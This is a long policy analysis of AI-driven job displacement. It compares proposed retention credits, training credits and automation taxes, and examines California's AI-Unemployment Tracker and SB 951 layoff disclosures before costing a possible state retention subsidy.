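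Moen's New Jersey bill would also offer a retraining credit that covers the full cost of a course, up to $1 million a year per company. The employee must have worked at the company for at least a year and must move into a "materially different role" within 18 months, but the employer would not have to keep the worker in that role for any set time. Germany's retraining benefit instead replaces part of the worker's pay and leaves the employer to pay for the course. Under both, the employer bears some of the cost, which discourages needless retraining.

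Other New Jersey lawmakers have proposed free training for employees whose jobs are at risk from automation, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S882*. The bill would also help with transportation and child care.

### Training credits in Congress

The training credits before Congress do not require employers to keep anyone, though training can make an employee more worth keeping. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in February. It would give employers a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. An employer would reach that limit by spending about $8,300 on an employee, which can include wages for time in class.

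An employer could claim this credit and dismiss the worker a month later. The employer could also train five claims examiners to use AI well enough to do the work of ten, then dismiss the other five. The credit would cover only training about AI, so it would not pay to retrain an examiner as an accountant.

The Investing in American Workers Act, a House bill from an Illinois Democrat, would guard better against windfalls. Congress.wiki describes a credit of 20 percent on training costs above the employer's three-year average, so the government would not pay for training the employer already provides. But extra spending also raises the average for later years. An employer that spends an extra $30,000 this year would gain $6,000. If the average covers the previous three years, it would then be $10,000 higher in each of the next three, and the employer would lose $2,000 a year in credits. An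 employer that claims the credit every year would gain little except getting the money sooner.

Senator Mark Warner argued for a tax credit modeled on the research and development credit (Office of Sen. Warner, 2025). He said the tax code rewards companies for investing in machines and software, "but not nearly enough ..." That is true of wages but less clearly so of training, which federal law taxes about as lightly as software.

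A stronger argument for subsidizing training is that the employer who pays for it may not benefit. The technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker Nvidia ran a task force on AI and jobs that reported in December 2026. The task force argued that companies may hesitate to pay for training when employees can leave before the company recovers the cost, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*.

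California congressman Sam Liccardo of San Jose also proposed tax credits in June for companies that train and hire workers, as part of an effort to expand partnerships between employers and colleges, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026).

### Charging employers that replace workers

Lawmakers can also make replacing workers more expensive. The New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025), from Senator Michelle Hinchey, would charge a company an extra 2 percent of its business income if automation led it to dismiss a set number of people or substantially cut that many people's hours. The number is 25 for companies with 100 to 250 employees and rises to 250 for companies with more than 1,000.

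A company with 1,000 employees and $50 million in business income could replace 99 people and pay nothing. Replacing one more would cost it $1 million, or $10,000 for each of the 100 jobs. Further cuts would not raise the charge, so a company that had decided to cut 100 jobs would have no tax reason to stop there. A company with no taxable profit would pay nothing, no matter how many people it replaced.

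Because a large cut in hours also counts, a company that used short-time work to avoid layoffs could owe the surcharge. The bill includes a second 2 percent surcharge for using AI to search or analyze databases, which a company could owe even if it kept all its workers. The state could waive the surcharge on job cuts for employers with a labor shortage, for some uses in farming, and for small businesses that need automation to survive. The money would go to retraining, other workforce programs or the unemployment insurance fund.

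New York's other bill, the State Assembly's *robot tax act* (2025), would charge a company for each worker it replaced with technology. The charge would equal all the taxes and fees paid on that worker's final year of employment, including state income tax and unemployment insurance, according to BillTrack50. This would make up for about one year of the state's lost revenue, but the company's savings would continue every year. If the tax came to $4,000 and the software saved $10,000 a year, the company would recover the tax in less than five months.

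A Mississippi bill would have charged employers with more than 50 employees up to $10,000 for each job lost to AI. MultiState reports that neither this bill nor New York's robot tax made much progress in 2026. A Minnesota proposal would instead give affected employees 90 more days of work at full pay, with access to retraining. For a $60,000 job, the 90 days of pay would cost the employer about $15,000.

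Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats want to tax AI. According to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay tax on their AI revenue or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for their services. If the companies passed the tax on to customers, AI would become more expensive compared with workers. Casar argues this would save jobs by helping to offset the tax break for automation.

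The announcement does not give a tax rate, but the rate would rise with unemployment. The revenue would fund new jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care. For models that anyone can download and run, the company using the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. Tax officials would therefore still have to decide in some cases whether AI had replaced workers.

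Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September that would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies. Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, reports that the money would pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. Like Casar's bill, the tax would affect an employer's choice between workers and AI mainly by raising the price of AI.

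| Bill | Sponsor | Trigger | Amount | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey A5316 | Moen | Headcount above the baseline while using AI | $3,000 per worker, up to $750,000 a year | Assembly committee, June 2026 |
| AI Workforce Training Act | Gottheimer and Lawler | Spending on AI training | 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee | House committee, February 2026 |
| New York S1854-A | Hinchey | Job or hours cuts above a threshold | 2% of business income | Senate committee, January 2026 |
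| New York A3719 | Burke | A job replaced by technology | One year of taxes on the job | Assembly committee, January 2026 |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Sales of AI services | Rate not announced | Introduced August 2026 |

FastDemocracy's *A 5316* lists the status of Moen's New Jersey bill, and LegiList's *S 1854* lists the status of Hinchey's bill. The federal bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and New York's will lapse at the end of 2026. Moen's bill has more time because New Jersey's session runs through 2027.

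### What AI companies and researchers propose

*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Brookings, sorts policies on AI and work into four groups. "Brakes", such as Illinois' ban on using AI in place of mental health professionals, slow automation. "Steers" influence the choices of employers and workers. "Buffers", such as unemployment benefits, reduce the harm from job loss. "Shifts" are deeper changes, such as a shorter work week or public ownership of some of the wealth AI creates.

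Brookings classifies New York's proposed taxes as steers, and a retention credit would belong in that group too. The report argues that governments need policies from all four groups, partly because AI will affect industries and regions unevenly. It also notes that the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want the tax code to treat labor and capital more equally. Sarita Gupta of the Ford Foundation, which helped fund the report, has similarly written that the tax code "shouldn't favor buying software over hiring people."

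AI companies have shown more interest in sharing the gains from AI and helping people who lose their jobs than in rewarding employers for keeping workers. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework, according to Brookings. It proposes a form of wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and an investment account for every American. An OpenAI white paper described a fund that would give the public a stake in AI companies, but did not endorse specific proposals.

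Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to the idea of retention in an essay in early 2026. He suggested that it may be possible to steer companies toward doing more with the same number of people instead of doing the same work with fewer. Brookings considers his remedies "only a sketch" so far.

The companies have a financial interest in which policies governments choose. They earn more when customers use more AI, including to replace staff. A tax on tokens would probably make AI more expensive, but wage insurance would not unless a tax on AI paid for it. A credit like New Jersey's could increase AI sales, because only employers that use AI can claim it.

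Nvidia has a similar interest, since it sells the chips that run AI. The task force it sponsored recommended an "AI Prosperity Fund" to support programs that help employers keep workers, as well as training and help for people changing jobs. EconoTimes reports that the money could come from existing workforce funds or the AI industry. The task force endorsed the general idea at the national level but did not specify an amount or a mechanism, so the cost can't be estimated.

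The same report found no sign of mass unemployment from AI in current data, but Equitable Growth's November 2026 paper, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers now. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted, adaptable measures over sweeping ones. By that standard, a narrow retention credit would be better than a tax cut for every employer, provided officials could target it.

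### Three ways to change the employer's choice

The firm from the earlier example plans to replace 100 of its 1,000 workers with software, and for 40 of those jobs it would save less than $10,000 per job each year. The government could preserve those 40 jobs with a credit for keeping workers, a lower payroll tax for all employers, or a tax on automation. If each policy shifts the firm's comparison by $10,000 a year per worker in favor of keeping the worker, the firm will make the same choice under all three, but the effects on the public budget will be very different.

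| | Retention credit | Payroll tax cut | Automation tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes for the firm | It receives $10,000 for each worker above 900 | It pays $10,000 less tax on each worker | It pays $10,000 a year for each job it replaces |
| Jobs saved | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Yearly effect on the public budget | Costs $400,000 | Costs $9.4 million | Raises $600,000 |
| What officials must know | How many workers the firm would keep anyway | The firm's payroll | Which jobs AI replaced |

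The credit's low cost in the table depends on the assumption of a perfect baseline. Without one, it would cost as much as the payroll tax cut. Supporters can reply that even a rough baseline is better than paying for every worker, and that the state can attach conditions that make false claims expensive. Such conditions work well for a retraining subsidy, since an employer is unlikely to send 50 people on a six-month course just to collect it, but a credit that only requires employers to maintain their headcount lacks this protection.

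A payroll tax cut is much simpler to run, because officials do not have to judge what any employer would have done without it. Its great weakness is its cost. The federal payroll tax pays for Social Security and Medicare, and a cut worth $10,000 per worker would have to remove all of that tax on a $65,000 salary, including the worker's half, with the employer keeping all the savings.

Defenders of a payroll tax cut would say that besides saving threatened jobs, it would encourage hiring and help new companies, which have no past headcount to measure against. If taxes on labor are too high everywhere, as Acemoglu and colleagues believe, lowering them for the other 900 workers also has some value. But the 4 percent rise in employment in their model came from lowering taxes on labor and raising taxes on capital together, so it does not show what a payroll tax cut would do alone.

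An automation tax raises money, but officials have to decide which jobs AI replaced. A firm might lose a large client and install new software in the same year, then blame all its layoffs on the lost client. It could also send the work to an outside company that uses AI and never employed anyone to do it. A new insurer built around AI would have no jobs to replace, so it would pay no tax and could undercut an older insurer that does.

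Taxing AI use, as Casar proposes, avoids most of these problems, because AI companies know how much they sell, and both new and old insurers would pay. But the tax would also apply when an examiner uses AI to work faster, even if that helps the firm compete and keep its staff. It might also have to be very high to save many jobs. If the AI that replaces a $65,000 worker costs $5,000 a year, a 50 percent tax adds only $2,500.

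Even a tax that saves few jobs could pay for retraining. When Bill Gates suggested a "robot tax" almost a decade ago, he said it could slow automation and raise money to help workers adapt. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports Casar's bill, points out that the tax would raise little if AI companies are wrong about replacing millions of jobs.

### Insuring workers instead of jobs

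In the example, the firm cuts 60 jobs under all three policies, so those workers would need other help. The main alternative to retention incentives is to let employers cut jobs and insure workers against the consequences. Litan proposes such insurance in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

Moen's bill proposes a type of insurance that could work alongside a retention credit. Someone who lost a job to AI and took a lower-paid one would receive half the difference in pay for up to a year, capped at $400 a week. A claims examiner whose salary fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 over a full year.

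That is less than the $10,000 subsidy in the example, and none of it would go to employers that would have kept their staff anyway. Wage insurance would also be easier to check, because payroll records show how much pay a worker has lost. And it encourages people to move to new work soon, because the bill requires them to accept a job within 26 weeks.

But $7,500 is small compared with the roughly $100,000 that a mass layoff can cost such a worker over time. Insurance also gives the employer no reason to keep anyone unless the employer helps pay for it. Moen's bill would add 26 weeks of unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI and enroll in training, but these would not count toward the employer's unemployment insurance tax, so the firm would not factor in this cost either.

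Insurance only for AI layoffs also requires proof that AI caused the layoff. New Jersey would presume that it did if the employer had listed the type of job in its advance notice, or had introduced AI in the previous two years that did substantially the same work. The Economic Policy Institute warns that a separate unemployment program for AI would raise difficult questions about who qualifies and would depend on Congress to renew it. It would rather improve unemployment benefits for everyone, so officials would not have to decide whether AI or a lost client caused a layoff. According to CBS News, Senator Ron Wyden's bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped.

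## How a California subsidy could be designed and paid for

As of early December 2026, California has not published a design for a retention subsidy. A bill to create one would have to specify who qualifies, where to set the baseline, what triggers a payment, how much the state pays and for how long, whether workers must train, and when an employer must repay the money. Older programs offer models for most of these choices, but few had to identify which jobs technology threatens.

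### Which employers and jobs qualify

A subsidy open to every employer would be the easiest to run and the most wasteful, because most of California's roughly 15 million private-sector jobs are probably in no danger from AI over the next year. A limit on employer size would exclude the big technology companies that need the money least, but also the employers that make the largest cuts. Limiting the subsidy to certain industries would be easy to check but too crude, since it might cover a bank's security guards and leave out a furniture chain's customer service staff.

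Limiting the subsidy to a list of occupations would better target the jobs that AI could replace. However, the quarterly payroll reports that employers send to the Employment Development Department (EDD) list each worker's wages but not their occupation. Employers would have to add job titles, and some would relabel workers to get the subsidy, for example by reporting office managers as claims analysts.

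Length of service is easier to verify because EDD can see how long someone has been on an employer's payroll. The best evidence that losing a job leads to large earnings losses comes from people who had worked at a firm for at least three or six years. A three-year minimum would therefore direct the money to jobs whose loss is known to cause lasting harm.

That rule would leave out newer workers, who may be feeling the effects of AI first. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found larger headcount declines among entry-level workers in exposed office jobs. Those declines combine layoffs with slower hiring, though, and a subsidy for existing staff would do nothing about slower hiring.

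Any list of occupations needs a measure of how exposed each one is to AI. California already uses two such measures in its unemployment tracker.

### What the AI-Unemployment Tracker measures

The tracker sorts new unemployment claims by how much of the person's old job AI could do. Applicants choose their last occupation from a menu, and the California Policy Lab gives each occupation two scores. The "potential" score depends on how many of the occupation's tasks a worker could do in half the time with a large language model. The "observed" score depends on how often people use Anthropic's Claude for those tasks. Each score is roughly the share of the occupation's tasks exposed to AI.

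Claims in the top quarter of scores count as highly exposed. On the potential measure, the cutoff is 0.49, or about half the tasks. Customer service representatives and software developers are in this group, while truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter. Claude's users are more likely to work in technology, which is one reason the lab publishes both measures.

Hyman and colleagues found that claims from workers in occupations highly exposed to AI did not surge statewide between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims from 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8 percent from 2017 to 2019, but the increase was not statistically significant.

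Monthly claims did rise among people with bachelor's degrees in jobs highly exposed to AI, from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from workers in highly exposed jobs rose by more than 50 percent and stayed high compared with the rest of the state.

AI may explain little of the early rise. The average AI exposure of Bay Area unemployment claims started climbing several months before ChatGPT came out, when technology companies were laying off people they had hired during the pandemic. The California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) reports that claims from the information industry have since fallen back to their earlier level. It finds the high claims of 2025 and 2026 harder to explain without AI,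 but does not treat them as proof that AI is the cause.

The researchers also tested whether the tracker could detect AI layoffs. They chose six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs and looked up the layoff dates in Cal-WARN notices. Claims from workers at these companies rose sharply from about 100 a week in the week of the layoffs, and a disproportionate number came from highly exposed occupations. About 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. The tracker can therefore detect a big AI layoff, but it misses many of the affected workers, and in this test the researchers already knew which employers and dates to check.

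The latest update to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) covers October. The three-month average of unemployment claims with high AI exposure was about 49,800 a month on the potential measure, down 1.3 percent from the month before, and about 64,500 on the observed measure, down 2 percent.

The tracker would work better for deciding when and where to offer the subsidy than for deciding which employers qualify. For example, the Legislature could open the subsidy in a region once highly exposed claims there had stayed well above their usual level relative to other claims for six months. On current figures, such a rule might open the subsidy in the Bay Area but not in most of the state.

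The score would not help EDD judge individual applications, because it is assigned to a whole occupation. A developer laid off because the employer lost its biggest client gets the same score as one replaced by an AI agent. A high score can also mean that AI makes a worker more productive and more worth keeping. And unemployment claims arrive only after people have lost their jobs, when it is too late to pay an employer to keep them.

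### What employers must disclose under SB 951

Employers know more about why they are cutting jobs than the tracker shows, and SB 951, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires some of them to say why. It adds to Cal-WARN, which requires employers at workplaces with 75 or more employees to give 60 days' notice before they lay off 50 or more people within 30 days, close down, or move at least 100 miles away.

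The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies when AI or other automation is replacing jobs and causes the layoff "in whole or in substantial part." The notice must then include "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. The employer must list the number, occupation and location of the jobs, the type of technology, and the tasks it will take over. EDD must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide summary every quarter.

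News reports disagree about when this begins. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives July 2027, but the law contains no start date, and California laws without one normally take effect on the following January 1, which would be January 1, 2027. EDD may not be ready by then. It had told legislators that, under an earlier and broader draft, it would need $1.8 million to set up the system and at least $400,000 a year to run it, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026).

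The law doesn't cover smaller layoffs. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, by the employment law firm Littler, notes that the law left Cal-WARN's thresholds and penalties unchanged. An insurer that lays off 49 claims examiners in one month doesn't have to notify anyone.

The employer also decides whether AI was a substantial cause. New York began asking companies the same question in 2025, and Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the following year. Yet Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted 142,393 job cuts that employers across the country attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts. Some companies seem more willing to mention AI to investors than to a labor department.

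A subsidy would reverse that incentive. Under Cal-WARN, an employer that fails to give a required notice faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, or $30,000 over 60 days, in addition to any back pay it owes. If the state paid $10,000 for each job threatened by AI, an employer with 50 such jobs could collect $500,000. Companies that now leave AI out of their notices would start to cite it, and EDD's quarterly summaries would become a less useful measure of AI's effect on jobs.

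Neither the tracker nor SB 951 covers jobs that employers never fill. Suppose an insurer with 100 claims examiners loses ten a year to retirement and other jobs, and gives their work to software. After three years it employs only 70 examiners, but nobody has filed an unemployment claim and the insurer has sent no notice. The state also wouldn't learn about tasks that disappear from a job one at a time while the worker stays on, perhaps with smaller raises.

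Legislators tried to cover part of this gap. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the bill would have required employers to notify EDD when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law instead requires EDD to report by January 1, 2028, on how AI affects hiring. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed making companies report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor.

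Failing to count jobs left unfilled after workers leave may not matter much for a retention subsidy, because the harm that best justifies the subsidy is the loss of earnings after a layoff, and workers who retire or move to better jobs do not suffer that loss. It does matter for estimating how many jobs AI has removed.

### The baseline and the trigger

Only the firm knows how many people it would keep without a subsidy. The state could estimate that number by applying the average change at similar employers to the firm's headcount from last year. A single company could do little to manipulate this estimate, but a subsidy based on it would give too little to the firms planning the deepest cuts.

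Suppose insurers cut 4 percent of their staff on average. An insurer with 1,000 employees would get a baseline of 960. If it planned to cut to 900 but a subsidy could persuade it to keep 940, it would still receive nothing. A competitor that grew from 1,000 to 1,050 employees for reasons unrelated to the subsidy would collect payments for 90 people.

The state could instead set the baseline using the layoffs that an employer announces under SB 951. If an insurer with 1,000 employees files notice of 100 AI layoffs, its baseline becomes 900, and the state pays for the people it keeps above that number. An employer would have some reason not to exaggerate, because it would have to tell those 100 people in writing that their jobs were ending, and its best employees might leave. This deterrent would be weaker if managers could quietly tell employees that the notice was a formality.

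Using the notice as the trigger would also leave enough time to prevent some layoffs. The insurer could file its notice and apply for the subsidy on the same day. EDD would then have ten working days to decide, as it does for Work Sharing, and would apply a fixed formula instead of negotiating. That would give the insurer about six weeks to withdraw some of the layoffs before they took effect.

Employers too small for Cal-WARN could file a voluntary notice with the same details. The state could ask these employers, and perhaps all employers, for further evidence that the work is gone, such as a cut in hours or a retraining plan. AI use alone, the trigger in New Jersey's bill, would give EDD almost no evidence of this, because most large offices now use AI.

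### How much to pay, and for how long

Unemployment benefits offer a natural starting point for the amount. The most a laid-off worker can draw, over 26 weeks, is:

26 × $450 = $11,700

With a subsidy of $11,700, the state could argue that it pays no more to keep a worker than it might pay after a layoff. That would cover a quarter of a customer service agent's $46,800 salary but only 9 percent of an analyst's $130,000 salary. It would therefore do more to protect the agent's job, unless the software that replaces the analyst costs nearly as much as the analyst does.

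Paying a percentage of wages would treat low-paid and high-paid jobs more evenly, but much of the money would go to keeping well-paid people, who often have savings and good prospects elsewhere. A flat amount is easier to defend if the aim is to protect the workers who can least afford a layoff.

How long the subsidy should last depends on how quickly the firm can shrink without dismissing anyone:

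years needed = share of jobs to cut ÷ share of staff who leave each year

A firm that normally loses a tenth of its staff a year would need about two years to cut a fifth of its jobs by not replacing people who leave. It may take longer, because people tend to stay in their jobs when few other employers are hiring.

This approach also costs the state less. If the firm has 100 more workers than it needs in January and ordinary departures bring that number to zero by December, it averages about 50 extra workers over the year. At $11,700 each, the state pays $585,000, or $5,850 for each of the 100 layoffs it avoids. The jobs still disappear, and the cost per job saved for a year is still $11,700.

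As software gets cheaper, employers will ask for larger payments over more years, and the state would have to refuse. A law could set the payment at $11,700 for the first year and half that for the second, and end it there.

### What workers would do with the time

People quit or retire from every part of a company, not only the department affected by AI. An insurer that wants to shrink through ordinary departures may therefore have to move claims examiners into accounting or sales as jobs open there. The examiners would need training for those jobs, so making training a condition of the subsidy is useful even for an employer that cares little about its workers' longer-term prospects.

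The state could copy Germany's 120-hour threshold for training and its rule against firm-specific training. A community college could run the course, so that the insurer doesn't just teach workers to use its own software.

Another useful condition comes from an earlier draft of SB 951, which would have required employers with more than 100 workers to give people about to lose their jobs to technology the right to bid first on other positions there. Legislators removed that requirement. Businesses would probably resist it as a general rule, but a company that accepts public money to keep its staff has less reason to object.

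Training conditions would also discourage some employers from applying. A worker who spends a day a week in class gets little else done that day, and a firm with ten employees may have nobody to cover. The state could require less training at small firms or pay more of the cost. It should probably keep the condition, because without training the subsidy may only delay a worker's layoff by a year.

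### Checks and clawback

EDD could pay at the end of each quarter, after using Social Security numbers to match the employer's list of subsidized workers to its payroll report. Waiting until then would reduce the amount the state has to recover if something goes wrong. EDD would also need to check the list against records from Work Sharing, California Competes and the Employment Training Panel, so that no employer is paid twice for the same hours or the same promise.

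The state could also hold back part of the money. If it kept a quarter of each payment until six months after the subsidy ended, an employer that dismissed workers as soon as the payments stopped would lose $2,925 for each of them. Withholding money is more reliable than trying to recover it later, because a bankrupt company can't repay anything.

The subsidy should not penalize an employer when workers quit, retire or are fired for serious misconduct. Some employers would then try to push people into quitting. The Employment Development Department (EDD) could detect this because people who feel forced out often claim unemployment benefits, and it would have their stated reasons for leaving on file.

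The harsher the clawback, the more of the money is likely to go to employers whose jobs were never in danger. A company that does not know how much work AI will take over next year will hesitate to promise that 100 people can stay, while a company with safe jobs can promise it easily. Losing the remaining payments and the holdback may be penalty enough for an employer that tried to keep its workers and failed. Full repayment could be reserved for employers that lied.

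A lottery would show whether the subsidy works. If more employers apply than the budget allows, EDD could choose among the qualified ones at random, then compare layoffs at the employers it chose and those it didn't over the next two years. The payroll records already exist, so the comparison would cost little. Some employers would think a lottery unfair, but it would give California a reliable count of the jobs saved, which most of the older programs never had.

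### Who could pay

California's Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of the Legislature (54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators) for any state law that makes any taxpayer pay more. In 2010, voters extended the rule to many charges that the state had called fees. Ordinary budget spending and new tax credits need only a simple majority.

SB 951 needed only a majority, but it passed the Assembly 56 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 10, narrowly meeting the two-thirds threshold a tax would need in each house. A tax would be much harder to pass than a disclosure rule, and the members elected in November would vote on it.

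The General Fund, the state's main account, can legally pay employers for a public purpose, but it has little room for new spending. The state constitution requires the Legislature to plan for a balance of zero or more in its discretionary reserve for the coming year (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The 2026–27 budget left $4.5 billion in that reserve.

The office's November outlook, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), projected that that reserve would be $2 billion below zero by the end of 2027–28, according to EconoTimes' *California’s Revenue Boom Fails to Resolve Long-Term Budget Imbalance* (2026). Annual deficits would exceed $15 billion from 2028–29. Becerra and the Legislature will have to close the $2 billion shortfall before they can pay for anything new.

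These forecasts come in a good year for the state's finances. Revenue has run $7.7 billion ahead of expectations since April, and unemployment fell to 5.0 percent in October, according to Newsroom America's *California Added 148,700 Jobs in 2026 as Unemployment Fell* (2026), which summarizes a release from Newsom's office. But a constitutional formula sends roughly 40 percent of General Fund revenue to schools and community colleges. Voters have also just allowed the state to put up to 20 percent of its tax revenue into its rainy-day fund, twice the old limit, so the state may save more of its revenue in boom years.

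A sudden end to the AI boom is the largest risk to this funding source. If it came in 2027, the state's annual deficit could reach $35 billion by 2028–29, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). The state would then be cutting programs while more employers were laying people off, though more for lack of money and customers than because of AI. A subsidy that depends on each year's budget could easily disappear just as employers began to rely on it.

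A **tax credit** would not need a yearly appropriation, which makes it steadier for employers but harder for legislators to control. Legislators could create it with a simple majority, but repealing it early would take a two-thirds vote because repeal would raise some employers' taxes. An expiration date in the original law would let the credit end without that vote.

The $5 million yearly cap on most business credits would limit what a large employer could gain. At $11,700 per worker, a company could claim the full credit for at most 427 workers, even if it claimed no other credits. An unprofitable startup would get nothing unless the state made the credit refundable, paying out in cash any part of it that exceeded the company's tax bill.

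GO-Biz's $819.8 million in available California Competes credits is permission to reduce future taxes rather than money already set aside. Unclaimed credits cost the state nothing, so using them for retention would reduce General Fund revenue, just as a new credit would.

**The unemployment fund.** Federal law lets the state use this money for Work Sharing benefits but not to pay employers for keeping staff.

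The fund also owed the federal government roughly $20 billion in 2025, from loans California took to pay benefits during the pandemic. Until the state repays the debt, the federal unemployment tax on California employers generally rises by $21 per worker every year, and the total increase reached $84 per worker for 2025. The General Fund pays the interest because federal law does not let the state use its regular unemployment taxes for that.

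More generous Work Sharing benefits would add to the unemployment fund's debt unless the Legislature also raised the state unemployment tax. It has room to raise the tax because California taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, the lowest amount federal rules permit. But employers already face a federal charge that grows every year, and a tax increase would need a two-thirds vote. The state could instead top up Work Sharing benefits from the General Fund, which would not add to the debt.

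**The employment training tax** raises only a little over $100 million a year at $7 per worker, and state law sets that money aside mainly for the Employment Training Panel. Raising $1 billion would take about $70 per worker and another two-thirds vote. The tax is better suited to paying for the courses. If training cost $3,000 per worker, a figure chosen only for illustration, $30 million would train 10,000 people.

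**A levy on AI companies.** Clause 9 of Newsom's order raises the idea of charging AI companies, but to fund beneficial AI, not job subsidies. The Legislature could pass its own levy for any purpose with a two-thirds vote.

In the order, the Governor of California put the AI industry's worldwide revenue at about $375 billion a year and counted 33 of the top 50 private AI companies in California. A levy on those companies' worldwide revenue would give them a reason to leave, and courts would probably strike it down. A levy on sales to customers in California would be safer, because a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. If those customers accounted for 5 percent of the $375 billion, a 1 percent levy would raise about $190 million.

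The companies would probably sue over that too. Federal law bars states from taxing electronic commerce if they do not tax similar sales made by other means. A broad tax on software and digital services would be more likely to survive a lawsuit, but it would also reach many businesses that have nothing to do with replacing workers.

### An illustration of the cost

The state has not estimated what a retention subsidy would cost. The table is only an illustration, based on California paying $11,700 per qualifying worker for one year. It excludes the costs of administration and training.

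| Who qualifies | Workers | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a highly exposed job, if a quarter of private-sector jobs are | 3.75 million | $43.9 billion |
| As many workers as there are highly exposed unemployment claims in a year | 598,000 | $7.0 billion |
| As many as the rise in highly exposed claims from people with bachelor's degrees since November 2022 | 36,000 | $421 million |
| California's share of the job cuts that employers attribute to AI | 17,900 | $209 million |

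The first row shows the broadest version, in which an employer qualifies just by having staff in exposed occupations. The tracker defines high exposure as the top quarter of scores, which may not be a quarter of jobs, so the number of workers is a guess. Even with half as many workers, the subsidy would cost about $22 billion, more than the $15 billion deficits the Legislative Analyst's Office expects from 2028–29.

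The second row multiplies the California Policy Lab's October average of 49,800 claims a month by twelve. Some people file more than once a year, and most of these layoffs probably had nothing to do with AI. If California tried to prevent all of these layoffs, it would spend nearly as much as this year's unexpected revenue.

The two narrow versions come closer to counting only the layoffs that AI may have caused. One uses the rise in monthly claims among people with bachelor's degrees, from 13,000 to 16,000, though some of that rise has other causes. The other projects the national count of AI job cuts to a full year and assigns California 11.5 percent, its share of the US population. California has more than its share of technology companies, so the true figure is probably higher.

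Both narrow cost estimates would fit within the credits GO-Biz already has available. But the 17,900 figure reflects what employers report when they gain nothing by blaming AI. If a subsidy led them to blame AI for just a tenth of the layoffs in the second row, the cost would be about $700 million.

The state would recover some of the money through lower unemployment benefits. Each layoff the subsidy prevented would save up to $11,700 if the worker would otherwise have filed a claim and drawn the maximum benefit for all 26 weeks. At the six companies in the tracker's test, about 58 percent filed. At that rate, the average saving would be about $6,800 even if everyone who filed drew the maximum. The saving would go to the unemployment fund, not the account that paid for the subsidy.

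These bills also include payments for jobs that employers would have kept anyway. If one in ten subsidized jobs would otherwise have been cut, the subsidy costs $117,000 per job saved, compared with the roughly $100,000 that a mass layoff costs a worker who earns $60,000. Even if a single year's payment prevented that entire loss, the subsidy would have to change about 12 percent of employers' decisions to cost less than the loss. Bartik's preferred estimate of this share for ordinary business incentives is about 10 percent.
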